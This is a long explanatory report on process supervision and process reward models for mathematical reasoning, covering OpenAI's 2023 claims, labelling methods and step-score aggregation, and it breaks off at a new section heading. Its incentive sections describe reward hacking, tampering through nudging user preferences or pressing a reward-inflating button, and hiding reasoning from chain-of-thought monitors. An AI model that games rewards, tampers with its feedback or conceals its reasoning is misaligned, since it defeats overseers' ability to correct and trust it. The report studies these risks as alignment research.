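# Process supervision as an alignment method: human-endorsed reasoning and hallucination detection with reward models

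## What process supervision is and which benefits were claimed for it

Process supervision is a method of training AI systems in which people, or models standing in for them, give feedback on each step of the system's reasoning. The usual alternative, outcome supervision, gives feedback only on the final result. Researchers have compared the two mostly on language models that solve mathematics problems, because a written solution divides naturally into steps and its final answer is easy to check. On 31 May 2023, OpenAI announced that process supervision had given it a new best result in mathematical problem solving. It also claimed that the method helps with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend.

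### Chains of thought and the models that score them

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed that language models answer hard questions better when they first write out a series of intermediate reasoning steps, called a chain of thought. With only eight worked examples in its prompt, Google's PaLM model reached the best score then known on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Developers have since moved from prompting to training. According to Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, today's reasoning models learn to reason at length in a chain of thought before they act or answer. They learn this through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

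Reinforcement learning requires a way to decide which attempts to reward. A short program can do this for a sum with a known answer. For other tasks, developers train a reward model, which scores another model's output. They can use the scores for reinforcement learning or only to choose among solutions. In the second use, called best-of-N, they sample N solutions to the same problem and keep the one with the highest score, which leaves the model that wrote the solutions unchanged.

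The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the two kinds of reward in a way that comes to this, for a problem *x*, a final answer *y* and a chain of thought with *T* steps:

$$R_{\text{out}}(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if a verifier finds } y \text{ correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$R_{\text{proc}} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

Here *r*_t is the score for step *t*, given the problem and everything written up to that point. If a ten-line solution goes wrong on line four, the outcome reward is 0, which doesn't distinguish line four from the three correct lines before it. The process reward scores each line separately. According to the textbook, outcome rewards are easy to obtain wherever a verifier exists, while process rewards take more work to collect and are easier to game if they are badly specified.

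Reward models come in the same two kinds. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from labels that mark the final answer as right or wrong. A process reward model (PRM) learns from labels that mark each step as correct, incorrect or sometimes neutral. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) built one of each at DeepMind. Both models made a prediction after every step, and they differed only in their training labels. Every step of a solution in the ORM's data had the same label, based on the final answer, while each step's label in the PRM's data showed whether the reasoning was correct so far. The ORM therefore estimates whether a solution will reach the correct answer, and the PRM estimates whether the steps so far are correct.

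### A right answer from wrong reasoning

One of the GSM8K problems shows how those estimates can differ. Tyrion changes his face mask two times every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The answer is 12, and one of the DeepMind models gave that answer. It correctly multiplied three outings by two masks to get six masks a day, but then stated that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day", that "there are 2 days in a day", and that 6 × 2 = 12.

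Both multiplications and the final answer are correct, but the sentence that joins the multiplications is nonsense. A program that compares 12 with the answer key will mark this solution as correct, while a person who reads it will reject it. Uesato and colleagues asked their annotators to point to the first major mistake in each solution, and the instructions counted any step that expressed incorrect information as a major mistake.

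Uesato and colleagues had the model write many solutions to each problem, trained it on those that ended in the right answer, and repeated the cycle. This method didn't check the intermediate steps, so the Tyrion solution would have been kept as a good example. They chose that solution because it was bad, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. To measure the frequency, they used trace error, the share of solutions with a right final answer that contain at least one wrong reasoning step. They kept it separate from the rate of wrong answers because wrong answers are easy to filter out, whereas a bad explanation that ends in the right number still reaches the student. The two kinds of feedback gave similar results on final answers but differed more on trace error.

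### What OpenAI claimed in May 2023

OpenAI published its announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), together with a research paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The paper reported that a PRM picked out correct solutions more reliably than an ORM on MATH, a set of problems much harder than GSM8K. Each text makes the safety case in two short paragraphs, which contain four claims. A fifth claim, about detecting hallucinations, comes from the introductions. Each of the five could be true even if the others were false.

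1. Step feedback directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. Process supervision, in the announcement's words, "directly trains the model" to write a chain of thought "endorsed by humans". The endorsement came from hired labellers. They marked a step as positive if it was correct, reasonable, easy to verify and moved the solution forward.
2. The resulting reasoning is more interpretable, because the model follows a process that people have approved. "Interpretable" could mean legible, so that a person can follow and check the reasoning, or faithful, so that the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. OpenAI did not say which it meant. Uesato and colleagues had already cautioned that written reasoning need not represent what happens inside the network.
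3. Outcome feedback can reward a misaligned process. The face-mask solution is a mild case. Lightman and colleagues had a worse one in mind, in which a model learns to exploit an imperfect measure of success. The general name for this is reward hacking: gaining a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.
4. Reward models can detect hallucinations. OpenAI wrote that either kind of supervision can train such a detector. Step labels have the added attraction that they give the exact location of an error.
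5. Process supervision has a negative alignment tax.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which OpenAI cites on the alignment tax, uses the term for what is lost by aligning a model, in that case performance. The size of the tax matters because a developer under pressure to release the most capable model has a reason to skip a safety method that weakens it. Alignment can also improve performance. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) uses the phrase "taxes/bonuses", and found that a prompt meant to make models helpful, honest and harmless lowered the scores of small models on one set of tests and raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

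OpenAI claimed that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, meaning that it improves performance rather than reducing it, because the process-supervised reward model (PRM) beat the outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) even when the researchers graded only final answers. The announcement limits the claim with the words "at least in the math domain". The matching sentence in the paper has no such limit, but both texts add that it is unknown how far the results extend beyond mathematics.

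### Which mistakes count as hallucinations

In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that even the best models "still produce logical mistakes, often called hallucinations". The paper first describes models that invent facts when they are uncertain, then moves within a sentence to the single logical error that derails a long solution. It cites a 2020 study of automatic summaries for the term, but that study used "hallucination" to mean text that the source document does not support, even if the text is true.

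In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace how the meaning of "hallucination" changed from output unrelated to the source text in machine translation, through its use in summarisation, to the present loose sense of anything fluent and factually wrong. In their example, a model reads a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who tests general knowledge might not, because it is true.

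This looseness affected how people understood OpenAI's claim. On the day of the announcement, Ben Winters, senior counsel at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told CNBC that he doubted the work would do much about "misinformation and incorrect results" in actual use (EPIC, 2023). He was thinking of what chatbots tell the public, while the experiments concerned lines of algebra.

Still, there is a case for defining hallucination broadly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, treats hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and includes both miscounted letters and invented birthdays as examples. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and other models gave answers as high as 7.

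Hallucination here means a statement that is false, invented or unsupported but presented as true. In a chain of thought, this includes errors of logic and arithmetic as well as errors of fact, such as "2 days in a day". When the question is only whether a text agrees with a given document, this report uses the phrase "supported by the source".

A definition this wide covers errors that need different detectors. One MATH solution shown to labellers rewrites 5x = 2(3x − 7) as 5x = 6x − 14, which anyone can check by redoing the multiplication. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three wrong titles, each plausible until someone looks it up. A reward model that catches bad algebra may be unable to detect a made-up title.

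### Three practices under one name

Writers use the term "process supervision" for at least three different practices, and OpenAI's claims do not all concern the same one.

In its narrowest sense, process supervision means labelling the steps of a solution to train a reward model, which is all that Lightman and colleagues did. They used one fixed model to write the solutions and stated that they did not try to improve it with reinforcement learning. They had lightly fine-tuned this model beforehand, on solutions filtered by final answer, so that it would put each step on its own line, but they never used the step labels to train it.

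Rewarding a model for its steps goes further, because the scores then change the model that does the reasoning. In one experiment, Uesato and colleagues had the model propose 96 candidates for each step, kept the one the PRM scored highest, and repeated this until the model reached a final answer or 15 steps. They then trained the model on the resulting solutions. Korbak and colleagues use "process supervision" in this sense and include rewards that have little to do with correctness, such as those for a shorter chain of thought, a certain style or the absence of offensive content. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) treat collecting step data and building PRMs as separate stages from using PRMs, and they divide that use into choosing among outputs and reinforcement learning.

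The broadest practice is building whole systems from steps that people understand. Ought, a research organisation, argued for it in 2022. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* illustrates the idea with an AI that must find a cheaper way to make lidar, the laser sensor in some cars. The AI prints out what it plans to do next, does it, and repeats. People occasionally audit a random printout and use their verdicts as a training signal.

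This practice has two versions. Ought's version seems to depend on keeping the opaque computation between printouts small. In the version from Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, the AI may brainstorm out of sight for five hours, provided that it has no internet access or human contact. Auditors then judge the step it proposes before anyone carries it out, and the training signal applies only to the thinking done since the previous step. This version does not rely on legible reasoning. According to *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, it took a 7,000-word comment thread to clear up a misunderstanding about what Karnofsky meant. Since January 2025, his version has also been called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

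| Claim of 2023 | Practice it concerns | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Step feedback rewards endorsed reasoning | Rewarding a model for its steps | Train on step scores, then let people check the new reasoning |
| The reasoning is more interpretable | Rewarding a model for its steps; building systems from steps people understand | See whether readers can follow the text, and whether the text reflects the computation |
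| Outcome feedback can reward a misaligned process | Rewarding a model for outcomes alone | Look for right answers with wrong reasoning, and for reward hacking |
| Reward models detect hallucinations | Labelling steps to train a reward model | Give the reward model texts with known errors |
| The alignment tax is negative | Labelling steps, where OpenAI measured it; rewarding a model for its steps, if that is the method developers adopt | Compare performance under both kinds of feedback, with the same base model and data |

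OpenAI's position on process supervision has changed since 2023. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that in developing reasoning models "we have strived to maintain the rule of not supervising the reasoning process". The company wants to read the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and a model that earns no reward for how its reasoning looks has no direct incentive to hide anything there. The rule excludes rewarding a model for its steps but allows a PRM that only ranks finished solutions, as the one in *Let's Verify Step by Step* did, so long as nobody trains the model on the top-ranked ones.

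## How a reward model learns to score reasoning steps

A process reward model (PRM) starts out as an ordinary language model. Developers split solutions into steps, label each step, and retrain the model to predict the labels until it can score every step of a new solution. They then decide how to combine and use the scores. Most of the difficulty comes from the labels, which determine what a score means. A score of 0.75 from one PRM can mean that a step is probably correct, while the same score from another means that the solution will probably still reach the right answer.

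### Cutting a solution into steps

Line breaks usually mark the steps. Lightman and colleagues had their model put each step on its own line. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who built PRMs for Alibaba's Qwen team, split solutions at blank lines, as described in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. These rules are easy to program, but they don't guarantee that each step contains only one inference. One step may state a single equation while the next contains three equations and a conclusion, and a mistake anywhere in the longer step causes the whole step to be labeled "incorrect".

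Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, call the notion of a step inherently ambiguous and warn that fixed markers can miss the decision points in a solution. Some developers therefore start a new step wherever the model that wrote the solution had low confidence in its next word. Others use a second language model to divide the text into pieces that each have a single purpose. The choice affects the solution's overall score as well as the labels, because some ways of combining step scores penalise a solution simply for having more steps.

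### Labels from people

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind collected a small set of 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Annotators had a reference solution, and every step from the first major mistake onwards counted as incorrect.

OpenAI's PRM800K, released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* in 2023, is about eighty times larger. Labellers read solutions to problems from the MATH dataset and marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was reasonable, correct and easy to verify but did not move the solution forward. Labellers marked anything that fell short of this standard as negative. A mathematically correct step could therefore be marked negative because its computation was too hard to check, so the labels reflect how easy the reasoning is to follow as well as whether it is correct. Labellers knew the correct final answer, but OpenAI withheld worked solutions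 to avoid biasing them towards one route.

In an early phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, labellers judged several alternatives for each step and could write their own if all of them were bad. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made no progress. In the second phase, labellers received whole solutions and stopped at the first negative step. This kept labelling costs down. It also made the comparison with outcome supervision fairer, because for a wrong solution the step labels then add only the location of the first mistake.

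Lightman and colleagues also chose which solutions to show labellers. They looked for "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current PRM scored highly despite their wrong final answers. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these, so labelling them was likely to improve it. They collected the second phase of data in ten rounds and retrained the PRM between rounds. In a smaller simulation, where a large PRM stood in for the labellers, this selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling solutions at random. It also skewed the data toward wrong answers. Only 14% of the solutions in PRM800K end in the right answer, so labellers had few chances to see a case like the face-mask problem, where the answer is right but a step is false.

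Before joining the second phase, each labeller had to answer 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. This was an entry requirement, so it does not measure the accuracy of the finished labels. OpenAI kept testing labellers during the work and removed those whose quality slipped. The raw dataset has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After the researchers discarded the quality-control labels and the steps that labellers could not finish, about 800,000 labels remained, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

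### Labels from sampled continuations

Seven months later, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, showed how to produce step labels without asking anyone to read a step. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure it, they cut a solution off after the step and had a language model, the "completer", finish it several times. A program then compared each final answer with the answer key. With *N* continuations ending in answers *a*₁ to *a*_N, and a correct answer *a*\*, the label for a step is one of these:

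$$y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if at least one } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of } a_j \text{ equal to } a^*}{N}$$

The researchers used eight continuations per step to label about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. The method needs an answer key and a lot of computing, though they say it costs much less than human labelling.

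Wang and colleagues checked the labels by marking 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels matched their marks on 86% of the steps when a 70-billion-parameter completer wrote four continuations. However, they trained their PRM on labels from a 7-billion-parameter completer and eight continuations, so the 86% does not describe the training data. The figure also comes from grade-school problems, where a sound step usually leads to the right answer.

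The hard labels became less accurate with more continuations, which the researchers attributed to false positives. A false step is labeled "correct" if even one continuation succeeds, so more attempts make this error more likely. If the completer recovers from a false step a quarter of the time, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%, with four continuations and about 90% with eight.

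### A correct step and a reachable answer

Human annotators judge whether a step is correct, while labels based on continuations estimate whether the model that writes the continuations can still reach the right answer from that step.

Suppose a solution contains a false step, but six of eight continuations correct the error or happen to cancel it. The soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1, though a person would mark the step as wrong. In the face-mask solution, the nonsensical sentence with "2 days in a day" already leads to 12, so nearly every continuation would end in the right answer and the sentence would get a score close to 1. The opposite error occurs on hard problems. If a step is sound but the completer can finish the problem only 5% of the time, there is about a two-in-three chance that all eight continuations fail and the step gets a 0.

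*Math-Shepherd* contains a real example of a process reward model (PRM) giving a false step a high score, though the error apparently went unnoticed. A question from a Hungarian school exam gives an arithmetic sequence whose first term is 18 and whose first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The solution that the paper presents as correct gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30*d*, where *d* is the difference between neighbouring terms, but the sum is 108 + 15*d*. The error need not affect the answer, because the seventh term must be zero whatever the first six add up to, which gives the right difference, −3. The PRM scored the false step 0.85, which is reasonable as an estimate of whether the solution would reach the right answer but poor as a judgement of the algebra. In a rival solution that ended in a wrong answer, the PRM scored the faulty second step 0.53 and later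 steps 0.38. An outcome reward model (ORM) preferred the rival, by 0.84 to 0.73.

Continuation labels are similar to outcome labels. DeepMind's ORM gave every step of a solution the label of its final answer, which amounts to judging each step by a single continuation, while *Math-Shepherd* uses eight. Its labels vary from step to step, so the result is a PRM in form, but no person has endorsed any of the steps. OpenAI's claim that process supervision rewards human-endorsed reasoning therefore applies to a PRM built this way only to the extent that good reasoning and right answers coincide.

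It is still useful to predict whether a step will lead to the right answer, because a step can be correct and lead nowhere, as the endless neutral steps in PRM800K did. Zhang and colleagues tried building solutions by generating eight candidates for each step and keeping the one their largest PRM scored highest. The average accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 66.5% when an ORM chose among eight finished solutions. They suggest that an estimate of future success would guide such a search better than a judgement of the current step. Some developers train models to predict both. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), describes two such systems, BiRM and DuaShepherd, which have separate outputs for the correctness of a step and the chance of reaching the right answer.

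### How noisy continuation labels are

Zhang and colleagues built a PRM from a large set of continuation labels and were disappointed with it. To find out why, they labelled the same 860,000 solutions in two ways, once with eight continuations per step and once by asking a 72-billion-parameter language model to judge every step. They trained one PRM on each set of labels and a third on PRM800K, then tested all three on ProcessBench, where experts have marked the first wrong step in each solution or recorded that there is none.

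| Source of the labels | Solutions in training | Average score on ProcessBench (F1) | Faultless olympiad-level solutions that the PRM passed | Accuracy in best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 86% | 64.9% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 95% | 65.3% |
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 54% | 65.9% |

A PRM gets a high F1 score only if it both finds errors and accepts faultless solutions. The second and third rows can be compared directly because they use the same problems and solutions. The first row is less comparable because PRM800K covers different solutions and only MATH problems, but its human labels gave the best results with less than a third of the data. The fourth column suggests one source of the noise. On the hardest problems, the PRM trained on continuations wrongly flagged an error in almost half of the faultless solutions, as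 would be expected if many sound steps had been marked 0 because the completer could not finish the problem.

The three PRMs rank in the reverse order on best-of-8, where only the final answer counts. Their scores differ by about a point, and a plain majority vote among the eight answers beat all three with 66.2%. The reversal still makes sense, because continuation labels predict whether the final answer will be correct, which is what best-of-8 measures. A developer who looked only at best-of-8 would have chosen the PRM that was worst at finding mistakes.

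To reduce labeling errors, the Qwen team kept a solution only if the continuations and the judge agreed on where the error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained. A PRM trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the continuation labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The discarded 60% doesn't measure how often the continuations were wrong, because the judge makes mistakes too.

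Zhang and colleagues also compared hard and soft labels on three million solutions. The choice made little difference until they applied the same filter, after which hard labels were clearly better. They explain that soft labels score many fully correct steps below 1, which makes correct and incorrect steps harder to tell apart, and that eight continuations give only a rough estimate of a step's success rate. If the true rate is one half, the standard error is about 0.18. For developers who must rely on continuations, Zhang and colleagues recommend counting a step as correct when at least one of the eight succeeds. Every stricter threshold they tried gave worse results, presumably because it labeled more correct steps as wrong.

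### Labels from repeated checks by a model

A language model can judge steps without continuations or the correct answer. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, had one model write eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, check every solution 16 times without an answer key. In each check, Qwen3-32B marked every step correct or incorrect, and the majority vote on each step became its label. The researchers then picked one written check that matched the vote on every step and used it as a training example.

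They labelled 788 steps from 75 solutions themselves, without seeing the model's labels. The majority vote agreed with them on 89% of the steps, and a single check on 76%. If each of the 16 checks had a 76% chance of being right on every step, independently of the others, the majority would have been right on about 98%. The shortfall suggests that the checks tend to fail on the same steps, since voting corrects only a model's random mistakes.

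Rahman and colleagues found that PRMs did slightly worse on ProcessBench when the checker that labelled their training data had seen the correct answer. They attribute this to the answer anchoring the checker, which then accepts flawed steps in solutions that end correctly and rejects sound steps in solutions that don't. OpenAI's labellers also knew the final answer, because it could help them resolve their own misunderstandings.

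| | PRM800K | *Math-Shepherd* | *ScalePRM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what labels a step | People | Continuations compared with an answer key | Majority of 16 checks by a language model |
| What a good label means | The step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify | The right answer is still reachable | The model usually finds the step correct |
| Access to the right answer | Yes | Yes | No |
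| Agreement with the researchers' labels | At least 75% on the entry test | 86% on 160 steps, with four continuations | 89% on 788 steps |

The percentages in the last row come from different problems, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They are also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the steps were correct. About 73% of the steps in PRM800K were correct, so on similar data, a labeller who approved every step would agree with the researchers about 73% of the time. Researchers can also create labels by deliberately inserting errors into correct text, which suits factual writing better than algebra.

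### Training the model to predict the labels

During training, the model reads a problem and its solution and produces a number between 0 and 1 at the end of each step. There are two common ways to obtain this number. Lightman and colleagues kept the part of the model that predicts the next word and trained it to predict a label, so the score is the probability the model gives to the label "positive". Zhang and colleagues replaced that part with two small layers that output a single number. Either way, the finished PRM can score all the steps in one pass.

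The training adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For a solution with *T* steps, where *y*_t is the label of step *t* and *r*_t is its score, the loss is:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, y_t \ln r_t + (1 - y_t) \ln (1 - r_t) \,\big]$$

A correct step (*y* = 1) with a score of 0.98 adds 0.02 to the loss. A false step (*y* = 0) adds 0.22 with a score of 0.20 and 3.91 with a score of 0.98, so confident mistakes produce by far the largest loss. With a soft label of 0.75, the loss is lowest when the score is 0.75. The score from a PRM that learns such labels perfectly will therefore equal the rate at which the completer recovers, even for a step that is plainly false.

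What a score means also depends on how the training data treats steps after the first mistake. DeepMind's data labels them all incorrect, so the PRM learns the probability that every step so far is correct. PRM800K mostly leaves them unlabeled, so a PRM trained on it learns mostly from steps that follow correct ones. Its score is closer to the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier ones are.

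### From step scores to one score

Suppose a PRM of the OpenAI type gives the five steps of a solution these scores:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The product of the scores is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.60, or about 0.11. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given the earlier ones, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct, which is why Lightman and colleagues used it. Wang and colleagues used the minimum, here 0.20, so a solution scores only as high as its weakest step. To locate the error, one can set a threshold, such as 0.5, and take the first step that scores below it, which is step four.

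Step five gets 0.60 even though it follows a step that is probably false, which shows a weakness of the method. Pan and colleagues attribute this kind of pattern to the loss function, which treats every step as a separate classification problem, so a later step can score well even if it rests on an earlier mistake. A PRM of DeepMind's type should not produce this pattern, because the first five steps cannot be more likely to all be correct than the first four.

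Multiplication also favours short solutions. Forty steps scoring 0.98 each multiply to about 0.45, while five steps scoring 0.90 each multiply to about 0.59. Using the lowest step score instead would rank the longer solution first, by 0.98 to 0.90. The product's ranking may be right, because forty small chances of error add up, but it is wrong if the PRM rarely gives more than 0.98, even to a step as safe as "let *d* be the common difference". The product also depends on how the solution is divided into steps. Splitting each of the five steps in two, with every half still scoring 0.90, lowers the product from 0.59 to 0.35 without changing the solution's wording.

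Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether to score a solution by the product or the minimum of its step scores, and whether to count neutral steps as good or bad. These choices hardly mattered, with the four combinations solving between 77.4% and 78.2% of 500 problems, a difference of four problems. They adopted the best combination, the product with neutral steps counted as good, but noted that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps.

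Neither rule has a clear justification when the labels come from continuations. Each score is already a forecast for the whole solution, and multiplying five forecasts of the same event makes no sense. Zhang and colleagues argue that the last step's score should be used as the score for the whole solution, and they found that this worked better for the PRMs they trained on continuations. However, their appendix shows that using the last score was never the best of the three rules for three PRMs that other groups had trained using the *Math-Shepherd* method.

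Four publicly available process reward models, including one from *Math-Shepherd*, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so these models were often scoring the answer rather than the reasoning, much as an outcome reward model does.

### What the scores are used for

The most common use is ranking solutions, as in best-of-N. A variant, weighted voting, adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the largest total. If three solutions that end in 12 score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and one that ends in 14 scores 0.9, best-of-N chooses 14 and weighted voting chooses 12. Weighted voting lowered the error rate by about one percentage point for Uesato and colleagues but made no noticeable difference for Lightman and colleagues. With *Math-Shepherd*, it helped on MATH and hurt on GSM8K. It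 works only where a program can check whether two answers are the same.

Flagging a step as wrong is the use closest to hallucination detection, and it requires a threshold. When OpenAI used its large PRM to label data for smaller ones, it counted a step as wrong if the PRM gave the negative label a probability above 20%. The researchers chose a low threshold because the PRM was slightly too likely to approve steps. Some errors get past any reasonable threshold. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the solution must find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. It counts five ways to swap balls of the same colour and arrives at 1/6. But after Alice's move, Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour she chose, and he can return either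 one, so there are ten ways and the answer is 1/3. The PRM missed this error, which a reader can notice only by redoing the count.

A system can also decline to answer when its scores are low. Uesato and colleagues reduced the share of wrong final answers from 12.7% to 2.7% by letting their system abstain on 30% of the questions. Abstaining is useful for a tutor or adviser that can pass a question to a person. Finally, the scores can serve as rewards in training. This requires much more reliable scores, because training changes the model that writes the solutions in whatever way raises its score.

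### PRMs that write out their judgement

A generative PRM writes its judgement as text instead of only outputting a number. In the simplest version, Rahman and colleagues trained a model to write "correct" or "incorrect" for each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. In a fuller version, the model explains each judgement before giving it. In one of the examples they gave their checking model, a student works out how much to invest at 7% interest, compounded quarterly, to have $60,000 after five years, and puts 1.0175²⁰ at about 1.419. The written check redoes the calculation, gets 1.41478, and marks the step as wrong.

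A person can read this reason and test it, which is impossible with only a score of 0.20. Writing out the reason also lets the model work through the step before judging it. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes several ways to extend this reasoning, including ThinkPRM, which trains on long chains of thought about each solution, and GenPRM, which writes and runs code to verify steps. To get a numerical score, a developer can use the probability that the model assigns to a word such as "yes" at the end of its critique. A developer can also take a vote across several critiques of the same step, as *ScalePRM* does when it makes its labels.

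A generative PRM takes more time and computing than an ordinary PRM because it writes a critique instead of scoring in one pass. The critiques don't always improve its judgements. On ProcessBench, Rahman and colleagues got a slightly higher score from the version that gave only its verdicts. A generative PRM also inherits the ambiguity of its labels. StepWiser, another system in the survey, writes out its reasoning about each step but learns from continuations, with rewards that depend on whether a step raised or lowered the rate of right answers. Training therefore rewards its critiques for predicting whether a step helps, even though they may read like a teacher's comments on whether the step is correct.

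## Arguments from incentives and learning theory

Researchers argued for process supervision before they had much evidence for it. Their arguments still matter because most of the experiments are in mathematics, while researchers hope to use the method on far more capable systems doing far less tidy work. Some of the arguments are about incentives, meaning which behaviour process and outcome supervision each reward. Others are about how much data a learner needs under each method.

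### Outcomes that can be gamed and outcomes that never arrive

Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought (2022) set out the incentive argument in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, which both the DeepMind and the OpenAI papers cite. They begin by explaining why people trust things they haven't yet seen work. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go by, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its plan and modules well.

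Training on outcomes gives developers no such reasons. They reward whatever scores well on a measure that is only a proxy for what they want, since nobody knows how to specify an objective like "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them". A weak system has few ways to raise its score except by doing the task, but more become available as systems grow stronger. If the easiest way is to compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution, training will eventually favour it.

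The second premise is that some outcomes arrive too late to train on. Developers can measure within minutes whether a video held a viewer's attention, but they can't wait thirty years to grade a forecast of a vaccine's long-term effects. If they train only on outcomes, AI will improve faster at holding attention than at forecasting or policy. Stuhlmüller and Byun want to split long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own. To decide whether to take iron supplements, for example, a system could search for studies, check whether each one was a randomised trial on similar people, discard those that fail and summarise the rest. A person can judge each step without waiting to see whether the supplements help. Stuhlmüller and Byun call this splitting the fundamental problem, but they don't show that it can be done for tasks such as AI policy.

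Their first premise also applies to their own proposal, because a person's approval of a step is also a proxy. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts this in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. He writes that such training rewards steps that look better than they are, and that the accompanying explanations may drift into subtle manipulation, or into plain falsehood where the auditor can't check. He still thinks this is much less dangerous than rewarding an AI for what it gets away with in the world, because the AI only learns to get a high score for a proposal.

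Judging steps also requires people to understand the task. Uesato and colleagues give the example of laying out a computer chip. An outcome-based method can measure a finished layout's power consumption and area and optimise those numbers, while a process-based method needs an expert to judge whether each placement is sensible. They conclude that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and that process feedback suits the others. For process-based methods to compete on more tasks, people would need to understand those tasks better, perhaps with AI systems helping them judge. An advantage of relying on human feedback is that it selects for steps people can understand.

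### Removing the reward for tampering

A more specific argument concerns tampering, in which a system corrupts the feedback it learns from. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to maximise its users' total satisfaction over many conversations. It could do this by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, a nudge may still change their later preferences, but their later ratings don't count towards the action that caused the change. Training therefore doesn't favour nudging, although the assistant could still do it. The alternative, detecting and penalising tampering, works only on tampering that somebody notices.

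Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) had already formalized the argument in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, and found that separate ratings are not enough. In their model, the agent sees the user's approval of an action plus an offset that depends on the situation the agent has just created. Suppose the agent can do its work, which has an approval of 1, or press a button, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the next score it sees. If the score always concerns the action just taken, work scores 1 and the button scores 10, so the agent learns to press the button even though it considers only the next score.

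Their remedy is to draw two actions independently from the same policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions. The agent carries out one, asks the user about the other, and learns only from that answer. If it presses the button with probability *p*, the average scores are:

$$\text{work: } 1 + 10p \qquad\qquad \text{button: } 0 + 10p$$

Work now leads by 1 for any value of *p*, because the bonus no longer favours the action that produced it. Having a person rate a written proposal before the agent acts on it has much the same effect. In a simulated 3D environment built for studying tampering, ordinary algorithms learned to tamper, but the decoupled ones did not. The proof assumes that tampering shifts all scores equally, so it doesn't cover an agent that persuades its user that pressing buttons is good. It also assumes that the user can foresee the consequences of each action, which brings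 back the problem of the chip.

For chains of thought, the tampering argument holds only if the judgement of a step doesn't depend on what happens later. Labels from sampled continuations, as in *Math-Shepherd*, break this condition, because a step that helps to fool the answer check gets a high score. The argument also fails if training maximises the sum of the step scores, because an early step is then rewarded for anything that raises later scores, including text that makes the judge more lenient. Uesato and colleagues avoided this in 2022 by treating each step as a separate episode with its own reward. Karnofsky's version of process supervision limits the training signal in a similar way. The argument doesn't apply to the many systems that use process rewards without such a limit.

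Grade-school mathematics could not test the argument about tampering, because a model solving word problems has no access to the answer key or to the person marking its work. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues listed tampering among the motivations for process supervision that still lacked empirical support. Experiments on MONA have since tested it directly.

### Whether such systems can compete

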